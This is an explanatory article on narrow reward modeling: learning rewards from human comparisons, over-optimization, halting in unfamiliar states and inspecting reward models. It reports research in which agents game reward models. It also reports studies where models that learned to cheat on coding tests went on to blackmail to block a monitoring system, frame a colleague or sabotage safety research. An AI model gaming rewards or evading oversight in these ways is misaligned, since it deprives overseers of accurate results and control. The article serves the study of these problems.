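# Narrow Reward Modeling: Learning Task-Specific Rewards From Human Feedback

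## What narrow reward modeling is and why it was proposed

Narrow reward modeling is a method for training an AI system to do one bounded task when nobody can write a formula for doing it well. People watch the system work and judge its behavior. A second model learns to predict their judgments, and the system then learns by trial and error to behave in ways that the second model scores highly. The method belongs to the field of AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Jan Leike and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind set out the general form in 2018. Two years later Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a narrow version that included a rule that halts the system outside its task and tools for looking inside both the system and the second model.

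### Tasks without a score

Games are convenient for AI research because they have a built-in measure of success, such as points in Atari or a win in StarCraft. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) contrasts them with tasks such as ordering food, answering email, writing software and running a business. These tasks have no built-in score, and success depends on what the user wants. The substitute measures that researchers invent often work badly. The paper gives the example of BLEU, a common score for machine translation, which tracks quality loosely and produces degenerate output when a system optimizes it directly.

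The gap has not closed since. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer, and developers have trained language models on such checks with great success. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for judging language models, notes that this success also exposed how many open-ended tasks cannot be checked automatically. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models is open-ended work such as creative writing, advice and brainstorming.

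A simulated robot learning to do a backflip is a small example of the same difficulty. The software that controls the robot is the agent. At each step it receives an observation, such as the robot's height and the speed of its joints, and chooses an action, such as how hard each joint pushes. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and a trajectory is the record of what the agent observed and did over a period of time. In reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a numerical reward at each step. Training adjusts the policy by trial and error so that the agent collects as much reward as possible.

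Someone has to supply the rule that produces those numbers, which is difficult for a backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes a hand-written formula that multiplies the speed of the robot's backward roll by a factor that grows with its height, the power going into its joints and its backward slide. These quantities tend to accompany a backflip but don't define one, so an agent that maximizes the formula may not do what its designers had in mind. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

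Yet almost anyone can tell a good backflip from a bad one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses such judgments to train an agent. A person watches two clips of the agent's behavior, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model (DeepMind (2017) called it the "reward predictor") learns to score behavior in a way that predicts these choices, and the agent trains on those scores instead of a hand-written reward. About 900 human judgments were enough to teach the agent a backflip.

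Narrow reward modeling trains a model of a person's judgment because reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could sit through and score. Demonstration works well when a person can perform the task, but no human can show a machine with many joints and a nonhuman shape how to move. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognize the right behavior but not produce it, and they wanted people with no technical training to be able to do the teaching.

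### Separating what to achieve from how to achieve it

The 2018 paper turned this algorithm into a research program. Leike and colleagues asked how to create agents that act in accordance with a user's intentions. They divided the question between a reward model, which learns from the user's feedback *what* to achieve, and an agent, which learns *how* to achieve it by reinforcement learning against the reward model. Both learn at the same time, and the user gives feedback throughout.

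The split has practical advantages. Developers can swap in a more capable agent and keep the same arrangement. When something goes wrong, they can check whether the reward model scored bad behavior highly or the agent failed to do what the reward model scored highly, since the two faults need different fixes. The user also doesn't have to work out which earlier actions caused a later result, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. For example, a player who has won a game of Go may not know which of a hundred moves won it. With reward modeling, the user only has to judge the result, and the agent learns in training which moves lead to it.

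Leike and colleagues give a short argument that a suitable reward function could exist. Let *H* be the set of all histories (sequences of actions and observations) in which the agent behaves as the user would want. If *H* is not empty, consider a reward function that rewards the agent every few steps if its history so far belongs to *H*, and gives no reward otherwise. An agent that maximizes this reward will stay within *H*. They acknowledge that this shows only that such a function could exist. A reward model must also have the capacity to represent the function, learn it from a practical amount of feedback, and generalize correctly to behavior that nobody has judged.

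The program rests on two assumptions, one of which is that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues support it by pointing out that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning has worked well on other concepts that are hard to define, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when given enough labeled examples. They concede that learned models can fail on inputs designed to fool them and on inputs unlike their training data, but they think these weaknesses are relevant to the assumption without contradicting it.

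The other assumption is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the behavior that leads to it. If so, users can train agents to do things they could not do themselves. "Easier" may mean requiring less labor or fewer insights, or something closer to its meaning in computational complexity theory, which studies how much work a problem requires. In an example Leike and colleagues take from that theory, finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip.

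"Narrow Reward Modeling" notes an exception to its assumption that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. A yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, so the outcome gives a judge almost nothing to work with, and checking whether "yes" is correct may take as much effort as answering the question from scratch. The paper argues that the assumption holds again when the user also asks for an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one.

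In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that the intuition comes from thinking about problems in the class NP, roughly those whose solutions are easy to check. Anyone who draws examples from that class will find that checking is easy. The objection does not refute the 2018 assumption, which covers only "many tasks", but it weakens the round-trip example as evidence about tasks in general. Researchers would then have to find out case by case how many useful tasks are easier to check than to solve.

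In a direct test on creative writing, Motwani and colleagues had a language model write several stories for the same prompt, compare them in pairs and select the one that won most often. A stronger model preferred the selected stories to unselected ones more than half the time, though any selection better than chance would achieve that. The advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one. More persuasively, after they later trained the smaller model on comparisons of this kind, guided by a changing list of criteria, human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

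Coding may be moving the other way. *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on rewards for coding agents, argues that reliably checking solutions has become harder than producing them. Users never state their intentions in full, so every automatic check only approximates what they want, and training against it widens the gap. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, Leike writes that people can still read and understand what current models produce, but that his team at Anthropic made little progress during 2025 on hard tasks with fuzzy standards of success.

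In the 2018 paper, Leike and colleagues aimed to identify the research that would show whether reward modeling scales. They warned readers not to take the program for "a plan that, when executed, achieves agent alignment." They considered only a single agent with a single user, and set aside whose preferences an agent should serve and how to weigh one user's preferences against another's.

### What "narrow" means

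Leike's team hoped to eventually apply reward modeling to broad and difficult domains, partly through recursive reward modeling, in which agents trained this way help people judge the next, more capable agent. The word "narrow" refers to a more modest aim. The term comes from a discussion of value learning, the attempt to build AI systems that learn what a person wants and help bring it about.

Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper, described two extremes of that attempt in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. An ambitious value learner works out a person's preferences about the very long term. If the person died tomorrow, it could go on pursuing their goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the sort of civilization people would have wanted. A narrow value learner learns the smaller goals a person is pursuing now, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday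 without inconveniencing anybody, or fixing a particular bug without introducing new ones.

Christiano thought the ambitious version would be very hard because people are uncertain and inconsistent about the questions it would have to settle, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. The narrow version looked tractable to him. One difficulty he saw was that people will eventually want machines to do much more than help with errands, since a sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than any human. But he suggested that narrow goals may cover more than they seem to. For example, people already have the goal of "remaining in effective control of the AI systems I deploy", and a machine could learn it without first working out what its owner ultimately values.

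Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, drew the distinction differently. In *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), he defined narrow value learning as producing the behavior people want in some limited domain, without expecting it to carry over to novel circumstances. Under this definition, narrowness is a matter of degree, ranging from very narrow systems that learn which food someone likes to very general ones that learn a person's life goals and help achieve them. If the domain expands to all possible inputs, the result resembles ambitious value learning.

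Christiano's definition depends on the kind of goal a system learns, while Shah's depends on the range of situations in which it behaves well. The backflip robot is narrow by both definitions, but other systems may be narrow by only one. A program that merely copies a person's actions counts as narrow value learning for Shah even if it represents no goals at all. A commenter pointed out that Christiano's definition would seem to exclude such a program. Shah agreed that the definitions differed but thought they referred to the same thing, since a program that copied people well enough would have to learn their immediate goals. Conversely, a machine that learned to keep its owner in control, and did so reliably in every situation it met, would be narrow by Christiano's definition but very general by Shah's.

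### Hubinger's proposal and his four criteria

Hubinger's usage is close to Shah's. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared eleven schemes for building powerful AI with machine learning, and "narrow reward modeling + transparency tools" is one of them. Its parts, in his order, are these:

1. For one particular problem, domain or environment, developers train a reward model on human feedback and, jointly with it, an agent that pursues the reward. For this step Hubinger adopts the 2018 method.
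2. The agent also learns to halt when it meets a state too far out of distribution, meaning too unlike the situations in its training. The aim is to keep it from carrying its training over to new settings in harmful ways.
3. People inspect the reward model with transparency tools, methods for finding out what a neural network computes internally (many researchers call them interpretability tools), and give feedback on what they find as well as on the agent's behavior.
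4. People inspect the agent in the same way. One property they might look for is myopia, which means that the agent cares only about the reward of the current step, or of the current episode (one run of the task from start to finish).

Most of these ingredients appeared as options in the 2018 paper. Leike and colleagues suggested that an agent might detect unfamiliar situations and defer to a human operator, and they listed interpretability among several ways to establish trust in a finished agent. Hubinger made both part of the scheme itself. He also cautions that he selected the versions he describes for analysis, and that an approach's developers or supporters might not endorse his account as the canonical one.

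He examines every proposal by the same four criteria, two concerned with alignment and two with cost and usefulness. Outer alignment is about whether developers would like a system that really was trying to achieve the training objective. In the backflip case, the objective is a high score from the reward model, so outer alignment depends on whether a robot pursuing that score would do good backflips. Inner alignment is about whether the trained system pursues the objective at all. If fast backward rolls always earned high scores during training, for example, the robot might have learned to pursue fast rolls for their own sake, and nobody would notice until it reached a setting where rolling fast no longer produced a good backflip.

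Hubinger has since defined both terms differently, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). There, outer alignment is the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that models do not generalize in misaligned ways. The newer wording reflects a concern with very capable general models. His 2020 analysis uses the earlier definitions, which apply equally to a simple robot.

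A proposal is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. Hubinger includes these two criteria because safety alone is easy to achieve. A proposal to build nothing would carry no direct risk, but it would leave the world as exposed to other people's AI systems as before.

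## Training a reward model and an agent on one task

The 2017 algorithm of Christiano and colleagues, on which narrow reward modeling still rests, repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts in its environment, at first almost at random, and the software records its trajectories.
2. The software cuts pairs of clips from the trajectories and shows them to a person.
3. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or reports being unable to compare the two.
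4. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.
5. The agent trains by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. Its behavior changes, and clips of the new behavior go to the person.

These steps run in parallel, so the agent doesn't wait for the person. OpenAI's backflip robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience while its human judge spent less than an hour on comparisons. The person gets comparisons most often at the start, and the rate halves each time the training time doubles. The early comparisons make the reward model usable soon, and the later ones keep it up to date as the agent's behavior changes.

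Christiano's team asked for comparisons because people's comparisons were more consistent than their numerical scores. They showed clips instead of single frames because people need a moment to work out what is happening in even a short scene. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame, so the team used clips just long enough to justify the time spent working out the scene.

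### Turning comparisons into rewards

A comparison tells the software which clip is better but not by how much, while reinforcement learning needs a number at every step. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the two. Let *R*₁ be the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts over the steps of the first clip, and *R*₂ the sum for the second. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

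*P* = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. Then *P* is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%.

Training compares this prediction with the person's actual choice. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss,

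loss = −[*μ*₁ log *P* + *μ*₂ log(1 − *P*)]

where *μ*₁ is 1 and *μ*₂ is 0 if the person chose the first clip, and the reverse if the person chose the second. In the example the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the person prefers the first clip, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the person prefers the second. Training adjusts the reward model to make the total loss over all comparisons as small as possible. A surprising choice therefore changes the scores more than an expected one. For a tie, both *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are one half, which pulls the two sums together. The software discards pairs that the person could not compare.

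The prediction depends only on the difference between the two sums, so sums of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can never determine the absolute level of a reward. Christiano's team therefore rescaled the rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before training the agent on them.

They also allowed for careless judges by assuming that 10% of answers are random. This lowers the 73% in the example only to 71%, but it has a larger effect when the sums are far apart. With a gap of 10, one mistake by the judge would produce a loss of about 10 under the plain formula. The assumption caps the loss on any one choice at about 3.

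### Results in robotics and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, although their training was less stable. The team also used a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task. On a task with a robot called Ant, human judges did better than the simulated one, apparently because the team had asked them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

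Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, agents learned a good deal in most of the seven games but often fell short of agents trained on the score. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons did better than the one trained on the score. An agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, so it learns little from the score, but the judges rewarded any progress toward passing.

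The team then turned to behaviors that had no reward function. Besides the backflip, they used 800 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an agent playing Enduro to stay level with other cars. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the figures may make the method look slightly better than it is. OpenAI also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and it produced a less elegant flip than the learned one.

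*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations to comparisons. An expert game tester recorded some play, and the agent learned to imitate it before the comparisons began. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. A simulated judge made the comparisons in most of the experiments. The agents became better than humans at Pong and Enduro, which imitation alone could not have achieved.

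Demonstrations helped most in games where good moves are hard to find by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned from comparisons alone made no progress. A judge can only compare what the agent does, so if the agent never does anything useful, there is little to learn from the comparisons. Demonstrations didn't help in several other games, and they made agents worse at Enduro, which the expert played poorly.

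### Why people must keep judging

Ibarz's team also tested what happens when the feedback stops by freezing the reward model from their most successful run on each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. In no game did the new agent do significantly better than one trained alongside its reward model, although a finished reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behavior that earned high predicted reward but not a high score in the game.

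Christiano and colleagues had seen a milder case in Pong. When they collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

Both cases have the same explanation. A reward model learns only from behavior that people have judged. As the agent improves, it moves on to behavior that nobody has judged, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Reinforcement learning then pushes the agent toward behavior that the reward model scores too high. If a person is still judging, clips of the exploit soon appear among the comparisons, the person rejects them, and the next version of the reward model scores them lower.

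Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models. Even with continuing feedback, though, the game score sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when some of the labels were wrong. Human judges also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which trapped some agents in repetitive and pointless behavior.

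### What the feedback costs

Continuous judging is affordable because each judgment takes only a few seconds. Christiano's contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison. About 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. The team estimated that without a reward model to stand in for the person, the agent would have needed about a thousand times as much human feedback.

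Judges also need less skill than demonstrators. The contractors had one or two sentences of instruction per task, whereas Ibarz's team needed an expert player to provide demonstrations.

Judgments do not necessarily use a person's time more efficiently than demonstrations. Each comparison carries very little information, and Ibarz and colleagues estimate the total at a few hundred bits per hour. In their experiments, adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, and even a fifth of the recorded play, usually a single episode, clearly improved results. A developer who can easily get a good demonstration should probably use it, but judgments make the method practical for tasks that no one can demonstrate.

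### Over-optimization

Optimizing an agent too strongly against its reward model can also make its behavior worse. At first, behavior improves as predicted reward rises, but past some point its true quality levels off and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimization. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges because human labels would have cost too much. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

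They used two methods of optimization. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the software keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. The other method was reinforcement learning. For both, the team measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, the gold score *R* followed these curves:

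- Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *α* reflects how quickly the true score improves at first, and *β* how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the answers are no better than the starting model's. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak and reaches zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The team fitted the best-of-*n* curve on values of *n* up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

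Gao's team traced the two coefficients to different faults. Some of the reward model's errors are random, so an agent that selects for high scores partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score. This makes the improvement smaller than predicted but does not reverse it. They attribute the eventual decline mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

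Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance. The small number of comparisons used to train a robot to flip may therefore not be enough for a task as varied as answering written requests, which is one reason to keep the task narrow.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(*K*, log *M*). Here *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developers allow. If *K* is not the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

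Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, fit the formula well. For the smallest reward model they tested, a plain logarithm fit almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact curve. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model instead of training an agent.

A gold reward model's labels always match its own scores, so both studies leave out the errors people make when they prefer an answer that only looks good.

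### Two tests from 2026

Recent work shows that over-optimization still happens with stronger models and newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and scientific questions, with a reward from a small AI judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger AI judge graded the agent on a separate set of questions, and this grade served as the true score. In the main medical run, the true score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the small judge's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%.

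The scientific run was worse, with its true score falling more than 21 points from its peak. Late in training, every answer ran to the maximum length, padded with repeated headings and placeholder lists. Hiding a random half of the criteria at each step made such tricks less reliable, but the score still fell by 16.4 points. This method also needs a list of criteria, which a reward model trained on comparisons does not have.

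Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, got a better result with a reward that stayed fixed during training. Their company's AI judge estimated the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem was correct. They first calibrated the judge on 1,024 labeled answers, so that about 80% of the answers scored at 0.8 should be right. A small language model trained on these estimates improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on a standard test, almost exactly its score when trained with the answer key. The average reward stayed slightly below the model's true accuracy throughout the run, with no sign of reward hacking.

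These findings are compatible. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained for only 100 steps, and the true score in Yang's runs was still rising at that point, though steps in such different setups are not strictly comparable. A mathematical answer is also either right or wrong, which leaves less room for padding than medical advice does. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the model usually failed, their judge became overconfident, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct when 17% were.

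Neither experiment took its reward from human comparisons, so they are indirect evidence about narrow reward modeling. Still, they suggest that a fixed reward can keep working for a while on a task with clear answers, and that good results early in training don't guarantee good results later.

### Remedies and their limits

Collecting fresh feedback, which is already part of the original loop, is one remedy. Gao and colleagues estimated its benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. If developers split training into *k* rounds and retrain the reward model before each one, the final true score rises by *βd* log *k*, so ten rounds would add about 2.3*βd*. This result is calculated, not measured, and assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same in every round. Even if they do, retraining would not reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from noise.

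Retraining takes computing time as well as human time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reduces both by updating only a small part of the reward model and feeding it information from inside the agent's network. On a standard test of dialogue, this raised the agent's win rate by 5.2% to 8.0%. But the updates used no new human labels. The reward model learned from pairs of answers ranked by its own scores, so nothing in the procedure corrects it if it overrates some kind of answer.

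Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that an agent and its reward model can end up with the same blind spots as they adapt to each other. Human judges protect against this only if they notice the bad behavior, and some of it fools them.

Another common remedy is to penalize the agent for drifting from the model it started as, which is meant to keep it near behavior that the reward model can judge. Training maximizes the predicted reward minus *τ* times the KL divergence from the starting model, where *τ* sets the penalty's strength. In Gao's experiments, however, the penalty worked like stopping the training early. It did not raise the true score at any given KL divergence, although the team warned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

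Aouad and colleagues propose that the limit on drift should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller limit wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimization. But KL divergence is a crude measure of risk, since a small, targeted change can alter behavior a lot and a large one can be harmless. The penalty also depends on a starting model that is already fairly good. A language model usually is, but a robot that starts with random movements has to drift far from them before it can do a backflip.

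Developers can also train an ensemble of reward models, each on a different sample of the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues averaged the scores of their ensemble and asked people about the clips that its models scored most differently. Choosing clips this way made performance worse on some tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than choosing at random. Later researchers treated large differences between the models' scores as a warning sign and lowered the reward where they occurred.

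Ensembles catch only some errors, and using them requires developers to train and run extra models. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Jacob Eisenstein and others, who write in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward models trained on the same people's comparisons can all learn the same mistake, such as favoring long answers. The models then agree with one another, so developers get no warning. To find such a mistake, developers need to collect more human judgments or examine the reward model's internals.

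## Keeping the agent within its task and inspecting both models

New feedback keeps a reward model accurate only on behavior that people have judged. The halting rule and the inspections in Hubinger's proposal are meant to guard against errors on other behavior.

### Halting in unfamiliar states

Developers fit an out-of-distribution detector to trajectories from normal operation. While the agent runs, the detector scores how unusual each step is. When the score passes a threshold, the agent stops, calls a person or switches to a simpler backup controller. Some detectors measure how far the current state lies from the average training state. Others predict the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and use the size of the error as the score. The prediction method can reveal a failing engine even when each sensor reading looks normal.

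With halting, outer alignment requires the reward model to be correct only over the domain where the agent, in Hubinger's words, "believes that it is on distribution". A reward model for backflips may give absurd scores to a robot on ice, but those scores do no harm if the robot always halts there. If the robot mistakes ice for an ordinary floor, the reward model's errors about ice matter. Halting on an ordinary floor by mistake makes the robot less useful but doesn't affect outer alignment.

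Hubinger finds it very hard to tell whether the proposal would meet this standard. It depends on how good the human feedback is, how difficult it is to train a reliable detector, and whether the agent can trick people into thinking it is doing well. It also depends on whether the reward model, which is only supposed to score behavior, starts to optimize for something.

Current detectors detect some changes much better than others. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft, introducing one of nine faults a third of the way through each run. Its main measure is the chance that a detector scores an abnormal step higher than a normal step at the same point in a run, so 50% is no better than guessing. The best detectors scored above 99% on noisy or missing sensor readings, but the best score was only 64% when the fault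 changed only what the main engine did. In that case, even the detector with the fewest false alarms would have flagged 76% of the normal steps in order to catch 95% of the abnormal ones.

A detector can also recognize a fault but raise the alarm too late. The detector with the best average score, 87%, raised its alarm an average of 272 steps after the fault began, out of 334 remaining steps. Its threshold was the highest score seen in normal flight, and few abnormal steps exceeded it. Another detector averaged 84% and took only 49 steps. A lander that shuts off its engines halfway down will crash, so even a prompt alarm helps only if there is a safe way to stop.

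*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether comparing how likely each change of state is forward and in reverse improves out-of-distribution detection, and found no added benefit. According to the paper, missed alarms can permit hazardous operation, while false alarms cause needless shutdowns or lead operators to ignore alerts.

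A method that detects unfamiliar states may still fail to identify when the agent needs help. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested agents on altered or harder versions of tasks they had mastered in training. At each step, an agent could hand control to an expert program, but incurred a penalty for doing so. The 19 environments included mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. None of the 23 methods for deciding when to ask did best in more than three environments. In several environments, asking at random with a well-chosen frequency beat more sophisticated methods.

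In 10 of the 19 environments, simple measures of the agent's confidence in its next action clearly outperformed an out-of-distribution detector. Danesh and colleagues suggest that such measures are often enough when a change affects the agent's behavior more than the appearance of its surroundings. They also found signs that an agent trained only to work alone does not learn to represent its own uncertainty in a way that is easy to read. If so, developers have to train the halting behavior deliberately, as Hubinger proposed.

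Language models can also stop when instructed to. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks, such as transferring money or granting someone access to a building, with instructions that left out something important. Telling the models when they must quit raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and more than doubled its safety score, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit. But every task contained a risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often these models would abandon ordinary tasks for no reason. It also tested ambiguous instructions, which an agent can encounter even in familiar surroundings.

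### When narrow training has broad effects

Recent experiments with language models show why it matters whether an agent carries its training into new settings. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a general-purpose model on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. Models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training. They also behaved worse in situations unrelated to coding. In one, the model could use blackmail to block a new monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that never learned to cheat did not get worse in these situations.

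The experiment reproduced a 2025 result by Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, in which models sabotaged safety research after learning to cheat on coding tasks. In both studies, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case largely prevented cheating from leading to other misbehavior, although Jose and Stastny note that another team found no benefit.

They also tried to prevent the spread by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model endorsed this view when questioned, even when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its answers poorly predicted how later training would affect it, which is one reason to examine a model's internals as well as its behavior.

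Rewarding good behavior in one area can also improve behavior in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The model did better than one trained for just as long on the standard data on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points higher. On one test with impossible coding problems, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

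Training on one task can therefore change behavior far outside it, for better or worse, depending on what the reward encourages. Errors in a narrow reward model can thus do more harm to an agent built from a general-purpose model than to a robot that starts with random movements and has no other behavior to corrupt. A halting rule could limit the damage, but neither experiment included one, and further training might weaken the rule because it is also learned.

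### Reading the reward model

The argument for inspecting the reward model is that an objective may be simpler than the behavior that achieves it. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) borrow an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a visitor riding to the airport through a strange city cannot predict the driver's turns but can predict the destination. Michaud, Gleave and Russell expect the gap in complexity between behavior and objectives to widen, because agents will grow more complex as they become more capable, while human objectives will stay about as complex as they are now.

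Inspecting the reward model could also reveal a fault before anyone trains an agent on it. But even a simple objective may have a complicated form inside a neural network, which has to recognize "at the airport" from raw pixels.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea with saliency maps, which show which parts of an input most affect a network's output. They used the maps to guess what a reward model was doing, then checked the guess with handmade inputs. In their simplest environment, an agent moves around a small grid and earns a reward of 1 when it covers the goal square. The reward model received images of the grid from before and after each move. To apply the true rule, it would have had to find the goal in the first image and check whether the agent covered it in the second.

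The maps showed that the reward model relied almost entirely on the second image. The team guessed that it had learned to give 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if not, which works because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. When they erased the goal from the image, the model gave a reward close to 1 although the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal and put the agent on one of them, it gave a reward close to 0.

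An agent trained on this faulty reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a new environment with two goals. There the reward model gave about 0 when the agent covered a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise, so reaching a goal was still the best option. The team pointed out that the reward model would fail badly if the grid contained an object that made all the goals disappear, since the agent would head for that object.

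In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward model relied on the score display, which changes at the same moment as the reward. In Breakout, where the display changes one step later, it relied on the ball, a far more sensible basis for predicting reward. An agent trained on the Seaquest model scored 712, compared with 1,746 for one trained on the true reward. The Breakout agent did no better relative to the true reward, scoring 142 against 360. The maps could show what a reward model depended on but could not predict how well an agent would do with it. One reason is that they treat all changes in reward alike, even though doubling every reward leaves the best behavior unchanged and a small change that reverses the order of the two best options can alter it completely.

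The team had fitted all these reward models to the true rewards, using records of expert play, not to human feedback. They expected this to produce more accurate models than noisy human judgments would, so the faults they found are probably not the worst a real project would run into.

More recent work builds reward models that are easier to read from the start. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use a network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a small number of active features, chosen from a much larger set. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as "ethical considerations" or "calculations and programming". The reward is a weighted sum,

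*r* = Σ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ

where *z*ᵢ is how strongly feature *i* is active and *w*ᵢ is its weight. A developer can see exactly how much each feature contributed to a score and can change a weight to alter the model's preferences. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weights of some safety features, the scores shifted on the answers they had targeted and hardly moved on others. However, another AI system wrote the descriptions of the features, so the sum is exact but its interpretation may be wrong.

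### Using a model's internals as the reward

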